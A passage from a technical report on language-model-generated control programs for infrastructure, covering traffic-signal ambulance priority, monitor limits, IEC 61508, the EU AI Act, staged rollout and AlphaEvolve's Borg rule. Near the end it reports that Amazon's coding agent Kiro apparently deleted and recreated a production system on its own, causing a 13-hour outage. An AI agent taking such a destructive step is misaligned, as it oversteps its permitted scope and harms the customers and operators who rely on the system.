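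| Controller | Ambulances, one every 5 minutes | All | Ambulances, one every 2 minutes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated programs | 14.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Handwritten rules | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| MaxPressure alone | 42.3 | 14.2 | 72.3 | 15.1 |

The handwritten rules nearly eliminate the delay for ambulances, while the generated programs make each one wait more than ten seconds. But other traffic does better under the generated programs. Lei and colleagues report that the average delay is 28 to 40 per cent higher under the handwritten rules. In the first scenario, the handwritten rules save an ambulance 13.9 seconds and add 3.3 seconds to the average driver's delay. In the second, they save 10.7 seconds and add 4.9. A few extra seconds at a red light matter little to an ordinary driver, so many cities would probably choose the handwritten rules.

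Part of this loss may be avoidable. Average delay under MaxPressure is already 14.2 and 15.1 seconds without any emergency rule, and giving ambulances immediate priority adds only 0.6 and 2.1 seconds. The rest of the loss comes from using MaxPressure for ordinary traffic. The generated program could control ordinary traffic while the handwritten rule handles ambulances, but Lei and colleagues report no result for this combination.

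They explain the longer ambulance delay by saying that the generated program also takes the surrounding traffic into account. The published code supports this only in part. Let *d* be the ambulance's distance from the intersection in metres. Each entry lane of the phase it needs gets 10 × (200 − *d*) points, and each lane of the other phases gets 2 points per waiting vehicle. If both phases have the same number of lanes, and leaving aside a small deduction for traffic on the exit lanes, a competing phase wins under these conditions:

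| Distance of the ambulance | Points per lane for its phase | Waiting cars per competing lane needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 199 m | 10 | 6 |
| 195 m | 50 | 26 |
| 190 m | 100 | 51 |
| 100 m | 1,000 | 501 |

The fixed order therefore guarantees that the emergency program runs, but not that the ambulance's phase is selected. At 199 metres, six cars waiting on a competing lane are enough to keep the ambulance at red. At 190 metres it would take 51 cars, a queue of nearly 400 metres. An ambulance travelling at 20 metres per second covers these 9 metres in about half a second, so the weak priority at the far edge can't explain most of the gap of 10 to 14 seconds.

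The second flaw is that the code gives an ambulance priority only if its distance from the stop line is greater than zero. At exactly zero, the code gives every lane 3 points per waiting vehicle, so an ambulance counts the same as a car. An exact zero may be rare in SUMO, but a real detector that rounds to whole metres could report one when an ambulance is first in line at a red light. Neither flaw would matter if the trusted code chose the emergency phase directly, as the handwritten rule does.

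The fitness function is another likely reason for the delay. It gives ambulance delay a weight of 0.6 and splits the other 0.4 between ordinary delay and queues, so a program that slightly delays ambulances can still score best if other traffic benefits enough. A city policy that ambulances always go first belongs in a fixed rule outside the search.

### What the limits let through

Runtime limits mostly check one decision at a time, and a series of permitted decisions can still do harm. In one recorded step of the *EvoSignal* search, the program under revision changed phase at 95.5 per cent of its decisions. Every change met the timing rules, but with five seconds of yellow per change, the signals were yellow about 16 per cent of the time, which wastes a lot of capacity in heavy traffic. A battery program can respect the power limit at every step and still leave the battery empty before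 an evening power cut. The steel program described earlier made only permitted requests, but the slab stopped getting thinner.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving vehicles. Safety filters typically check for collisions and for leaving the road, but not whether a command leaves the vehicle enough energy and time to reach its checkpoints.

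Engineers can catch some of these cases with limits that cover longer periods. The battery could keep a reserve charge that the program may not use, and the steel mill could switch to the three simple rules after two passes without progress. Engineers must anticipate the harm to set such a limit. Harm that spreads over several intersections is harder to prevent, because a signal can follow all its own rules while sending more cars down a short road than the next intersection can clear.

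Faulty sensors are more serious because they can give the program and its monitor the same false reading. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 60 centimetres, the program keeps the valve open, and the monitor detects no problem, so it does not intervene.

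Better checking code can't solve this. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any monitor that has to tell apart two states requiring different decisions. Let *a* be the highest probability that it approves an unsafe action, *b* the probability that it fails to approve a useful one, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the sensor readings differ between the two states. Then

a + b + δ ≥ 1

When the sensor is stuck, a full tank and a half-full one produce identical readings, so δ is zero. A monitor that allows filling at most 1 per cent of the time when the tank is full must therefore refuse it at least 99 per cent of the time when the tank is half full. The monitor cannot improve on this without additional information.

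A second sensor of the same type may fail for the same reason as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated components remain vulnerable to shared faults, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main shared-fault concern in the digital control systems of nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For the tank, a float switch near the top would be a better backup for a pressure sensor than a second pressure sensor. At an intersection, the conflict monitor and the maximum-wait timer are useful partly because neither depends on the vehicle detectors.

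A high-priority rule can do the most damage when its sensor fails. Suppose the ambulance detector gets stuck reporting an ambulance 50 metres away on the east–west road. The emergency program then gives every east–west lane 1,500 points at each decision, so a competing lane would need more than 750 waiting cars to get a green light. The handwritten rule would keep the east–west light green without exception. The maximum wait therefore has to override any emergency request that has lasted longer than an ambulance could plausibly need to get through.

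## Laws and safety standards for critical infrastructure

Before a generated program can run a public system, the operator has to convince people such as an assessor or a road authority that it is safe. After an accident, the operator may have to convince a court as well. Most of the rules they apply cover either human-written code or models that run during operation, and a generated control program doesn't fit either category well.

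### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, and the standards for process plants and machinery build on it. It is not a law, but contracts and regulators often require it. Engineers begin with the hazards. They define safety functions that prevent each one, such as closing a tank's inlet valve before it overflows, and give every function a safety integrity level (SIL) that reflects how much risk it must remove. For functions that act continuously or more than once a year, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures:

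| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure per device every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that fails at random, like a relay that sticks. Software fails whenever its inputs trigger a fault, so the standard instead prescribes methods for developing it, which become stricter at higher levels.

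A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, so an operator can avoid most of its requirements by keeping the generated program out of all safety functions. At an intersection, this means that a conflict monitor independent of the program must protect against simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic. Under IEC 61508, engineers also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. A city with 500 signals would therefore have to plan for a dangerous failure somewhere every 200 hours (about eight days) and show that its monitors can handle it.

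The conflict monitor doesn't cover every hazard. If the city's analysis lists an ambulance stuck at a red light as a hazard, the emergency rule becomes a safety function with its own SIL. This is another reason to prefer the short handwritten emergency rule described earlier to a generated one.

### What IEC 61508 requires of software

If generated code performs a safety function, engineers must be able to trace every safety requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Some generated code may not trace back to any requirement. For example, no requirement explains the rounding to multiples of 3 in the generation 19 traffic program. An engineer would have to justify the rounding or delete it, and deleting it would create a new program that needs new tests.

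The standard also calls for reviews, with more independent reviewers at higher levels. It calls for restrictions on risky language features such as pointers, recursion and dynamic memory, too. Anvil and the traffic whitelist already exclude most of these features.

Test coverage is easy to achieve for a short program, but it proves little. IEC 61508 highly recommends that tests run every statement from SIL 2 and take every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4, they should also show that each condition affects the outcome. For the faulty two-line tank program described earlier, two tests are enough for complete coverage:

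| Tank full | Button pressed | Valve | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | closed | passed |
| no | yes | open | passed |

These tests meet the coverage target even for SIL 4, but they miss the overflow that the model checker found, which happens when the tank is full and the button is pressed. The standard recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

### The language model as a development tool

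IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the harm a fault in them could do. A text editor is in class T1 because it cannot add errors to the finished software on its own. A test tool is in T2 because it can miss an error but not create one. A compiler is in T3 because its output becomes part of the software, and a language model that writes control code belongs there for the same reason.

For a T3 tool, engineers need evidence from validation, a record of successful use, or both that it conforms to its specification or manual, and they have to justify each new version. They can test a compiler against the definition of its programming language, but no such document determines which program a language model should return for a given prompt. The same prompt can also produce different programs, and a supplier may replace a hosted model at any time. There is no accepted method for qualifying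 a language model as a T3 tool.

If engineers have no evidence of conformity, the standard instead requires them to take effective measures to control failures that faults in the tool could cause. For a control program, this could mean verifying the finished code as if an unknown programmer had written it and protecting the plant with an independent safety function. The assessor decides whether these measures are enough.

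The simulator is a T2 tool in final testing, because a fault in it can only hide an error. During the search, it is arguably a T3 tool, because its scores determine which candidate survives, so a fault can affect the delivered code. The cache simulator selected a faulty program in this way because it relied on the candidates' own memory figures.

One of the standard's tables lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it doesn't rule out using a model to write code beforehand.

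Newer documents address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. The certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that this technical report offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's published scope for the series adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. The part with examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. An operator can use TR 5469 to structure a safety argument but cannot yet get a program certified against it.

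### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

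The European Union exempts systems already in service by December 2027 until their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as cities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amended Act makes it harder to classify a traffic program. AI used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shortens queues might count as optimisation, but it also controls traffic lights, so its failure could endanger road users.

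The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not analytics software that doesn't directly change the signals. A city should expect its program to count as high-risk if it is an AI system at all, even if the signals have a conflict monitor. The guidelines do take into account backup systems that could prevent the harm, but the dangers they name for a similar traffic control system include gridlock and blocked ambulances, which a conflict monitor doesn't prevent. The draft dates from May 2026, before the amendment, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

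In the other sectors, a program's classification again depends on whether it protects people and equipment or only saves money. The draft counts AI that monitors water pressure as high-risk, but not AI that predicts the load on a data network. By the same reasoning, a program that disconnects an overheating power line would qualify as high-risk, while one that charges a battery when electricity is cheap normally would not. A gas or heating program would qualify if it prevents dangerous pressure, but not if it only saves fuel.

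According to the draft, the rules cover only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. A supplier may not know whether a customer has been identified as critical, because the customer doesn't have to disclose this. The customer can still require compliance in the contract.

Providers of high-risk systems have several duties. A provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a city that runs its own search is both a provider and a user. The law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration among the duties. Providers also need technical documentation, automatic logs, a quality management system, and evidence that the system is accurate, robust and cybersecure. They must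 monitor the system in service and report serious incidents.

For infrastructure, the provider assesses conformity itself. This saves time, but there may be no independent check of the evidence until something has gone wrong. Having an engineer approve each program doesn't remove the high-risk classification, because the draft requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't consider it when classifying them.

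The AI Act's data rules partly match the distinction between search scenarios and held-out scenarios. The Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation of the system before it enters service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It puts data used to tune the system in a separate category. If no AI model is trained during development, the data quality rules apply only to the testing data, which must represent the place where the system will be used. A program for Hamburg would need tests with Hamburg's roads and traffic, even if it had done well in Jinan and Hangzhou.

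### Is a five-line program an AI system?

All these duties depend on whether the program is an AI system in the first place. Suppose a search produced this code for scoring a lane:

```
score = 2 * stopped
if stopped > 5:
    score = score + 3
if exit_full:
    score = 0
```

The language model stays on the developer's computer, and the traffic cabinet contains only these five lines. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The program works without human intervention and changes traffic lights. It never adapts, but the Act doesn't require that. It is less clear whether the program infers anything.

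The argument that the program is an AI system rests on how it was produced. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and allow an element of the definition to be present in only one of them. Inference includes deriving an algorithm from data during the building phase, and the search derived its rule from simulator results. The Act exempts systems whose rules were defined by "natural persons" alone, but no person chose the threshold of 5 or the bonus of 3.

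A comparison with ordinary machine learning supports this reading. A decision tree learns a series of if–else rules from data, and developers can export the trained tree as a few lines of code that look much like the program above. If freezing the rules were enough to put a system outside the Act, many trained models would fall outside it too.

One argument is that the five-line controller is not an AI system because the language model and the search did the inferring, and neither is part of the installed program. On this view, the five lines are only the output of an AI system, like a letter written by a chatbot. The Commission's guidelines also exclude classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules and can come from trial and error. Under the guidelines, the decision depends on the architecture and functionality of the specific system, and these five lines have the architecture of conventional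 software.

If code counts as AI because a language model wrote it, the same five lines would be exempt had an engineer thought of them, so two intersections could run identical files under different laws. Applying this reading to all code written by language models would also classify a great deal of ordinary software as AI.

That last problem disappears if classification depends on who chose the rule rather than who wrote the code. An engineer who tells a model to double the number of stopped vehicles, and add 3 when that number exceeds five, has chosen the rule, and the model only writes it down. In a search, the rule comes from data. On balance, the guidelines support treating programs found by search as AI systems and programs whose rules an engineer dictated as conventional software. This leaves cases in between unresolved, such as a program that an engineer found by search and then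 largely rewrote.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The human rights organisation ICCL criticised the Commission's first version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Until a court rules, the safer choice is to prepare the evidence for a high-risk system, much of which an operator needs for functional safety anyway.

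In some designs, there is little question whether AI is part of the running system or only a development tool. If a neural network counts vehicles in camera images, the controller already contains AI. If a language model rewrites the program every week from operating results, it is difficult to argue that the model is used only in development.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can be unreliable and invent information. A model that only writes code in advance makes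 no decisions during operation, but the warning would apply if engineers installed its code in a safety function without checking it.

The EU's definition question matters less here, because the agencies allow their guidance to cover conventional automation as well. Several of their recommendations apply directly to generated control programs:

- Operators should first consider whether an established method meets their needs. For a traffic signal, this means comparing the program with MaxPressure or a well-tuned timing plan.
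- Testing should start on dedicated test systems, where simple simulations allow quick changes. It should then move to more realistic equipment, including real controllers connected to a simulated plant, and reach the production system only after that.
- Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional control.
- Where AI updates control logic during operation, people should be able to intervene at defined points.
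- Operators should log inputs and outputs, and add failures of the AI system to their emergency plans.

CISA and its partners also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires. They give no figure for how well a program must perform, or for how far its performance may drop before the fallback takes over.

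### Security zones and rules for changing software

Under IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, engineers divide a plant's systems into zones by their security needs and control the connections between zones, called conduits. The search for a program could run in a development zone with internet access, while the signal controller sits in a control zone without it. The conduit between them would accept only signed program files. The conflict monitor or emergency shutdown system belongs in a separate zone, so that an attacker who takes over the controller cannot also switch off its protection. The four security levels in IEC 62443 measure resistance to increasingly capable attackers and are different from SILs.

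In the North American power grid, the mandatory standard CIP-010-4 governs changes to important control systems. Operators must record which software each system runs, including custom software, and authorise and document changes. For the systems with the greatest potential impact, they must also test changes before installing them, where technically feasible. This test checks that security controls still work, so a generated program could pass it and still control power flows badly.

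Traffic signal rules mainly restrict timing. The US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* recommends a yellow light of 3 to 6 seconds and enough time for a pedestrian to cross at 3.5 feet per second. A 70-foot crossing therefore needs 20 seconds, and a program that could end the phase earlier might leave someone in the road. The runtime limits should include both times. In Europe, EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including protection against conflicting greens. These rules don't specify how well a program must choose between two permitted phases.

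### Matching the requirements to evidence

| What the operator must show | Evidence that could meet it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous states are prevented even if the program fails (IEC 61508) | independent conflict monitor or shutdown system with the required SIL | nothing fundamental |
| Safety code meets its requirements (IEC 61508) | traceable requirements, reviews, coverage, model checking | proofs for many programs with timers |
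| The code-writing tool is trustworthy (IEC 61508) | verification of the finished code, independent protection | an accepted way to qualify a language model |
| Test data represent the site (AI Act) | held-out scenarios from local roads and detectors | an agreed number and range of scenarios |
| The program is accurate and robust (AI Act) | held-out results, input searches, detector-fault tests | pass marks for decision quality |
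| People can oversee and reconstruct decisions (AI Act, CISA) | readable code, logs, a manual switch to the fallback | agreement on how closely staff must watch fast decisions |
| Only the approved program can run (IEC 62443, CIP-010-4) | signed files, separate zones, change records | nothing fundamental |

The methods for protecting equipment and controlling software changes are mature because they don't depend on who wrote the program. The evidence on how well the program makes decisions is weaker. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a numerical threshold for a traffic signal or a pump. An operator has to choose a standard and justify it. For example, the standard could require that the program do no worse than the current controller on any held-out scenario and never keep a driver waiting longer than two minutes.

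Under the AI Act, revising a program is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for the change in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's purpose. An operator could try to plan for new programs by fixing the whitelist, runtime limits, test scenarios and pass marks, and treating every program that stays within them as a foreseen change. This fits the wording of the definition, but no established practice confirms it. IEC 61508 is stricter for code in a safety function. It requires engineers to analyse the impact of each change and verify the affected parts again, which would be hard to do every week.

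## Staged rollout and the record in production

Engineers move an approved program from the test computer to the street in stages, so that a fault missed by every earlier test harms as few people as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for controllers trained by trial and error. It allows full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the earlier version.

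### From replay to every site

Replay runs the program on recorded inputs from the real site, such as last month's detector readings. Real recordings contain gaps, duplicate counts and wrong lane numbers that a simulator doesn't produce. Replay shows how often the program would have chosen differently from the existing controller, but not whether its choices would have been better, because a different choice would have changed the queues that followed. If the program gives the left turn a green when the existing controller kept north–south green, the recorded queues after that point no longer apply.

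This matters less where decisions barely affect later inputs. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes rules for ordering stock. Software tests rules that were never in use by running them on logged data, then selects one for the next period. Customers mostly want the same goods whatever the warehouse ordered, so the recorded demand remains usable.

In shadow running, the program receives live inputs and logs its choices while the existing controller keeps running the signals. This tests how the program handles late readings and disagreeing clocks, and whether its memory use grows over weeks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments with software upgrades for robots and similar agents. In each run, shadow running exposed an average of 17 cases of drift from the intended policy and 8 of unstable retrying that isolated tests had missed.

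Shadow logs are easy to misread. Suppose the program would give green to the left turn, but the existing controller doesn't. Thirty seconds later the same cars are still waiting, so the program chooses the left turn again. The log may show the program choosing the left turn ten times in a row, although one green would have cleared the queue.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing solves this problem without involving any drivers. Engineers install the program on a real signal controller and connect it to a simulator, which supplies detector signals and moves simulated cars according to the lights. They can then unplug a detector, stop the program in the middle of a decision or cut the power during an update, and check that the fallback controller takes over. They should also rehearse the rollback. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollback succeeded in only 78 per cent of attempts under sensor noise.

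In a canary release, the program controls real traffic for the first time, at a few sites. Its results should be compared with those of the old program over the same period, because traffic also changes with the weather and the season. *Simple is Better* (2026) describes such a comparison at Bailian, Alibaba's service for running language models. The paper does not describe the new scheduler as the work of a language model, but the method is the same. On one day in May 2026, engineers sent a third of the requests to a cluster with the new scheduler and the rest to a cluster with the old one. They sized the clusters so that each processor received the same number of requests. Under the new scheduler, the average wait for the start of a reply was 39 per cent shorter, and the time for each further piece of text was 51 per cent shorter. Changes in demand from day to day cannot explain the difference,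 because both clusters were measured on the same day.

A city can't split the cars at one intersection between two controllers like this. It could alternate the controllers week by week at the same sites and leave some similar sites unchanged for comparison.

Gradual expansion can reveal harm that no single site shows, such as when neighbouring signals let traffic into a short road faster than they let it out. Adding unusual sites early, such as a junction with a tram line or five arms, is more informative than adding 50 that resemble the first.

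| Stage | Stop if | How to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | the program crashes, returns an invalid score or exceeds its time limit | nothing to undo |
| Shadow running | any of these faults occurs, or the program slows the existing controller | switch off the shadow process |
| Hardware in the loop | the fallback, the maximum wait or the rollback fails even once | restore the old version on the test device |
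| A few sites | delay exceeds that at the comparison sites by a margin fixed in advance, or a runtime limit steps in too often | hand over to the old controller, still installed on site, after the normal yellow and all-red steps |
| Gradual expansion | one site has a dangerous fault, since all the others run the same code | return every affected site to the old version |

Engineers should write the stopping rules before a stage begins, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result once they have one. Rollback can also cause harm if it happens everywhere at once. If thousands of home batteries returned to their old program at the same moment, they might all start charging together. The operator should therefore switch them back in groups unless the fault is dangerous.

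### Three million hours without a failure

A clean record at a few sites says little about rare failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, takes three million hours of operation without such a failure.

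| Trial without a failure | Controller-hours | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 controllers for two weeks | 3,360 | one failure per 1,120 hours (47 days) |
| 1,000 controllers for one week | 168,000 | one per 56,000 hours (6.4 years) |
| 1,000 controllers for 125 days | 3,000,000 | one per million hours (114 years) |
| 1 controller for 342 years | 3,000,000 | one per million hours (114 years) |

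A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The count of hours restarts at zero for each new program. If a model rewrote the program every week, as Sommer and colleagues suggest for home batteries, a thousand copies would together run each version for at most 168,000 hours.

The calculation also assumes that controllers fail independently, but copies of one program share all its faults. Suppose the program fails whenever snow covers the detectors. A thousand copies could run for 125 summer days without a failure, then all fail on the first snowy morning. For a fault that depends on a city-wide condition that changes once a day, the trial provides 125 observations, not three million hours. By the same rule, up to 3/125 of days, or 2.4 per cent, could still be bad, which is almost nine days of city-wide failure a year.

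Microsoft had a fault of this kind in 2026. According to the company's initial report, as summarised in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), a July fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365 contained a bug that made them lock up under a certain type of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred. A thousand servers accumulate over two million hours of operation in that time. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

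Operating hours from different seasons, road layouts and kinds of event are stronger evidence than the same number from similar sites. For rare duties, engineers should count events instead of hours. Showing that an emergency rule fails for fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 takes 3,000 ambulances without a failure, however many hours that requires.

### Versions, origins and drift

Engineers can roll back only if they know exactly what to restore. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the whole configuration, rather than the model alone, as the unit of rollback. For a traffic signal, this would include the program, the table that links detectors to lanes, the runtime limits and the fallback. If a new program came with a renumbered detector table and engineers restored only the program, the old program might use a through lane's detector to measure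 the left-turn queue.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls how a company's staff use language models. If a new set of rules fails to load, the gateway keeps the last good one. Administrators can see both the version they have saved and the version in force, and the gateway records every change in an append-only log. A city with 500 traffic signals needs the same information, because a signal cabinet that was offline during an update may still be running the old program.

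The record should also show where the code came from. *HELIOS* (2026), a system that evolves rules for allocating cloud resources, archives the model's exact input and full response for every round. For infrastructure, the operator should add the model's version and settings, the parent program, the search scenarios, the simulator version, the test results and the hash of the final file. The operator should also keep the file itself, since running the prompt again may produce different code. If engineers discover that a prompt contained an outdated road plan, they can use the record to find every program descended from that prompt.

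A program can also become unsuitable even if its code doesn't change. Operators should compare live inputs with the range covered in testing, and retest the program when demand leaves that range, roadworks change the lanes, or a new type of detector is installed.

The logistics company SF Express has published results from such a program in daily use, although the program decides appeals about liability for damaged parcels rather than controlling equipment. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model drafted rules from records of experts' work. A person refined the rules every day for 22 days, and the result was 1,193 lines of Python that run without a language model. Human auditors still review every case, and the table shows the percentage of the program's decisions that matched theirs.

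| Cases | Always approve | Program | Program with a language model as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to refine the rules | 74.6 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| 1,462 held out | 76.6 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6 | 76.8 | 72.5 |

On the held-out cases, the program beat approving everything by about ten decisions, which is well within the margin of error, and its lead in the recent week is not clear-cut either. The program is still more useful than blanket approval, which would never catch an unjustified appeal. The fallback made the results worse, most of all on the newest cases, because the language model rejected too many appeals. A fallback therefore needs retesting under new conditions as much as the program does.

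Zha and colleagues also report an apparent fall in accuracy, from 81.1 to 77.3 per cent, that came from testing two versions on different sets of cases. The fall disappeared when they tested all versions on the same set. Operators need one fixed test set for comparing versions, plus fresh cases to detect drift.

Some systems respond to drift by rewriting the program during operation. In *Autopoiesis* (2026), a language model revises a cluster's scheduling rules as its load changes. Shen and colleagues report that, at best, it ran 1.79 times as fast as an earlier system on real machines. A poor scheduling rule slows the cluster. At an intersection, rewriting the control code within minutes would leave no time for shadow running or any later stage.

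### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The best-documented generated control program in production ranks machines in Google's data centres. The scheduler there, Borg, must place each job on a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor capacity is idle, it can't accept another job, and the idle capacity is stranded.

Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found is

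score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Among other considerations, Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and reach 2 only when *c* equals *m*, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses both resources evenly. The first two terms favour machines with more room. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, the scores are:

| Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
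|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

On the last machine, the job would leave 18 cores free but only 2 gigabytes of memory. Like the traffic programs, the rule only ranks options that other code has already accepted, so a bad score cannot put a job on a machine without room for it. The published function would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, so it also depends on the surrounding code to handle that case.

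The search started from the rule then in use and scored candidates in a simulator built from past snapshots of jobs and machines. Google's engineers tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to all data centres. Measurements afterwards agreed with the simulator. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred the readable code to a neural network because engineers can debug it and predict its behaviour. The company's account does not describe any stages between the held-out test and the full rollout, or give a margin of error.

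A May 2026 update from Google DeepMind adds results for other rules but gives no new figure for this one. In the Spanner database, revised rules for merging stored files reduced the data written per request by 20 per cent. A search for cache replacement rules took two days, compared with months for earlier work by people.

### Deployments outside Google

Other work on computing clusters has mostly reached the trial stage. Shen and colleagues found that most results on real clusters were 1.02 to 1.79 times as good as those of the methods they replaced. One system, Glia, cut delays by a factor of more than 4.5, but on only four processors. Google's 0.7 per cent may well save more in absolute terms. *GenAI for Systems*, a review from February 2026, found that production schedulers still relied on rules written by engineers, and that machine learning mainly supplied estimates and advice. In networking,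 it found that engineers typically check generated policies in simulation or emulation before deployment.

Most reports from other companies come through Google, which sells AlphaEvolve. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from customers. FM Logistic reports warehouse routes 10.4 per cent better than an already optimised baseline, which save staff over 15,000 kilometres of travel. The retailer Coolblue improved the demand forecasts behind its purchasing by more than 5 per cent. The supply-chain company Kinaxis describes early tests on benchmark data, and the chipmaker Infineon initial experiments. None of these statements includes a count of failures in operation.

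*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 papers on controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Two of the papers, from the same research programme, reported energy savings of 47.9 per cent in tests in a real office that lasted about seven and a half weeks in total. The language model itself chose the settings during operation, so the result is weak evidence of how finished code would perform. In another paper, software generated conventional controllers from a description of the building, but the researchers tested them only in simulation.

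In energy, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans power flows, raising the share of cases in which it finds a workable solution from 14 to 88 per cent. Google DeepMind does not report any use of the network on a live grid. For factories, the PLC studies described earlier report benchmark results, which do not show whether manufacturers already run such code without reporting it. Code for traffic signals has been tested in the simulations described earlier, but there is no known field trial.

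### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

The outages reported so far followed ordinary software changes in which AI tools had some part, and none involved a control program found by search. The causes are often in dispute.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud customers in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by autonomously deleting and recreating the system. Amazon blames user error, because a misconfigured role gave too much access, and says the same could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be true, since Kiro needed that access to delete the system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

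Amazon's retail site then had several outages in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, the same risk that Wu and colleagues describe for prompts. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false.

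Surveys suggest that production incidents linked to AI-written code are common, but they can't establish the causes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81 per cent of 300 engineering leaders linked at least one production incident in the previous six months to AI coding tools. Undo, a debugging company with an interest in the result, ran the survey. The leaders also said that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

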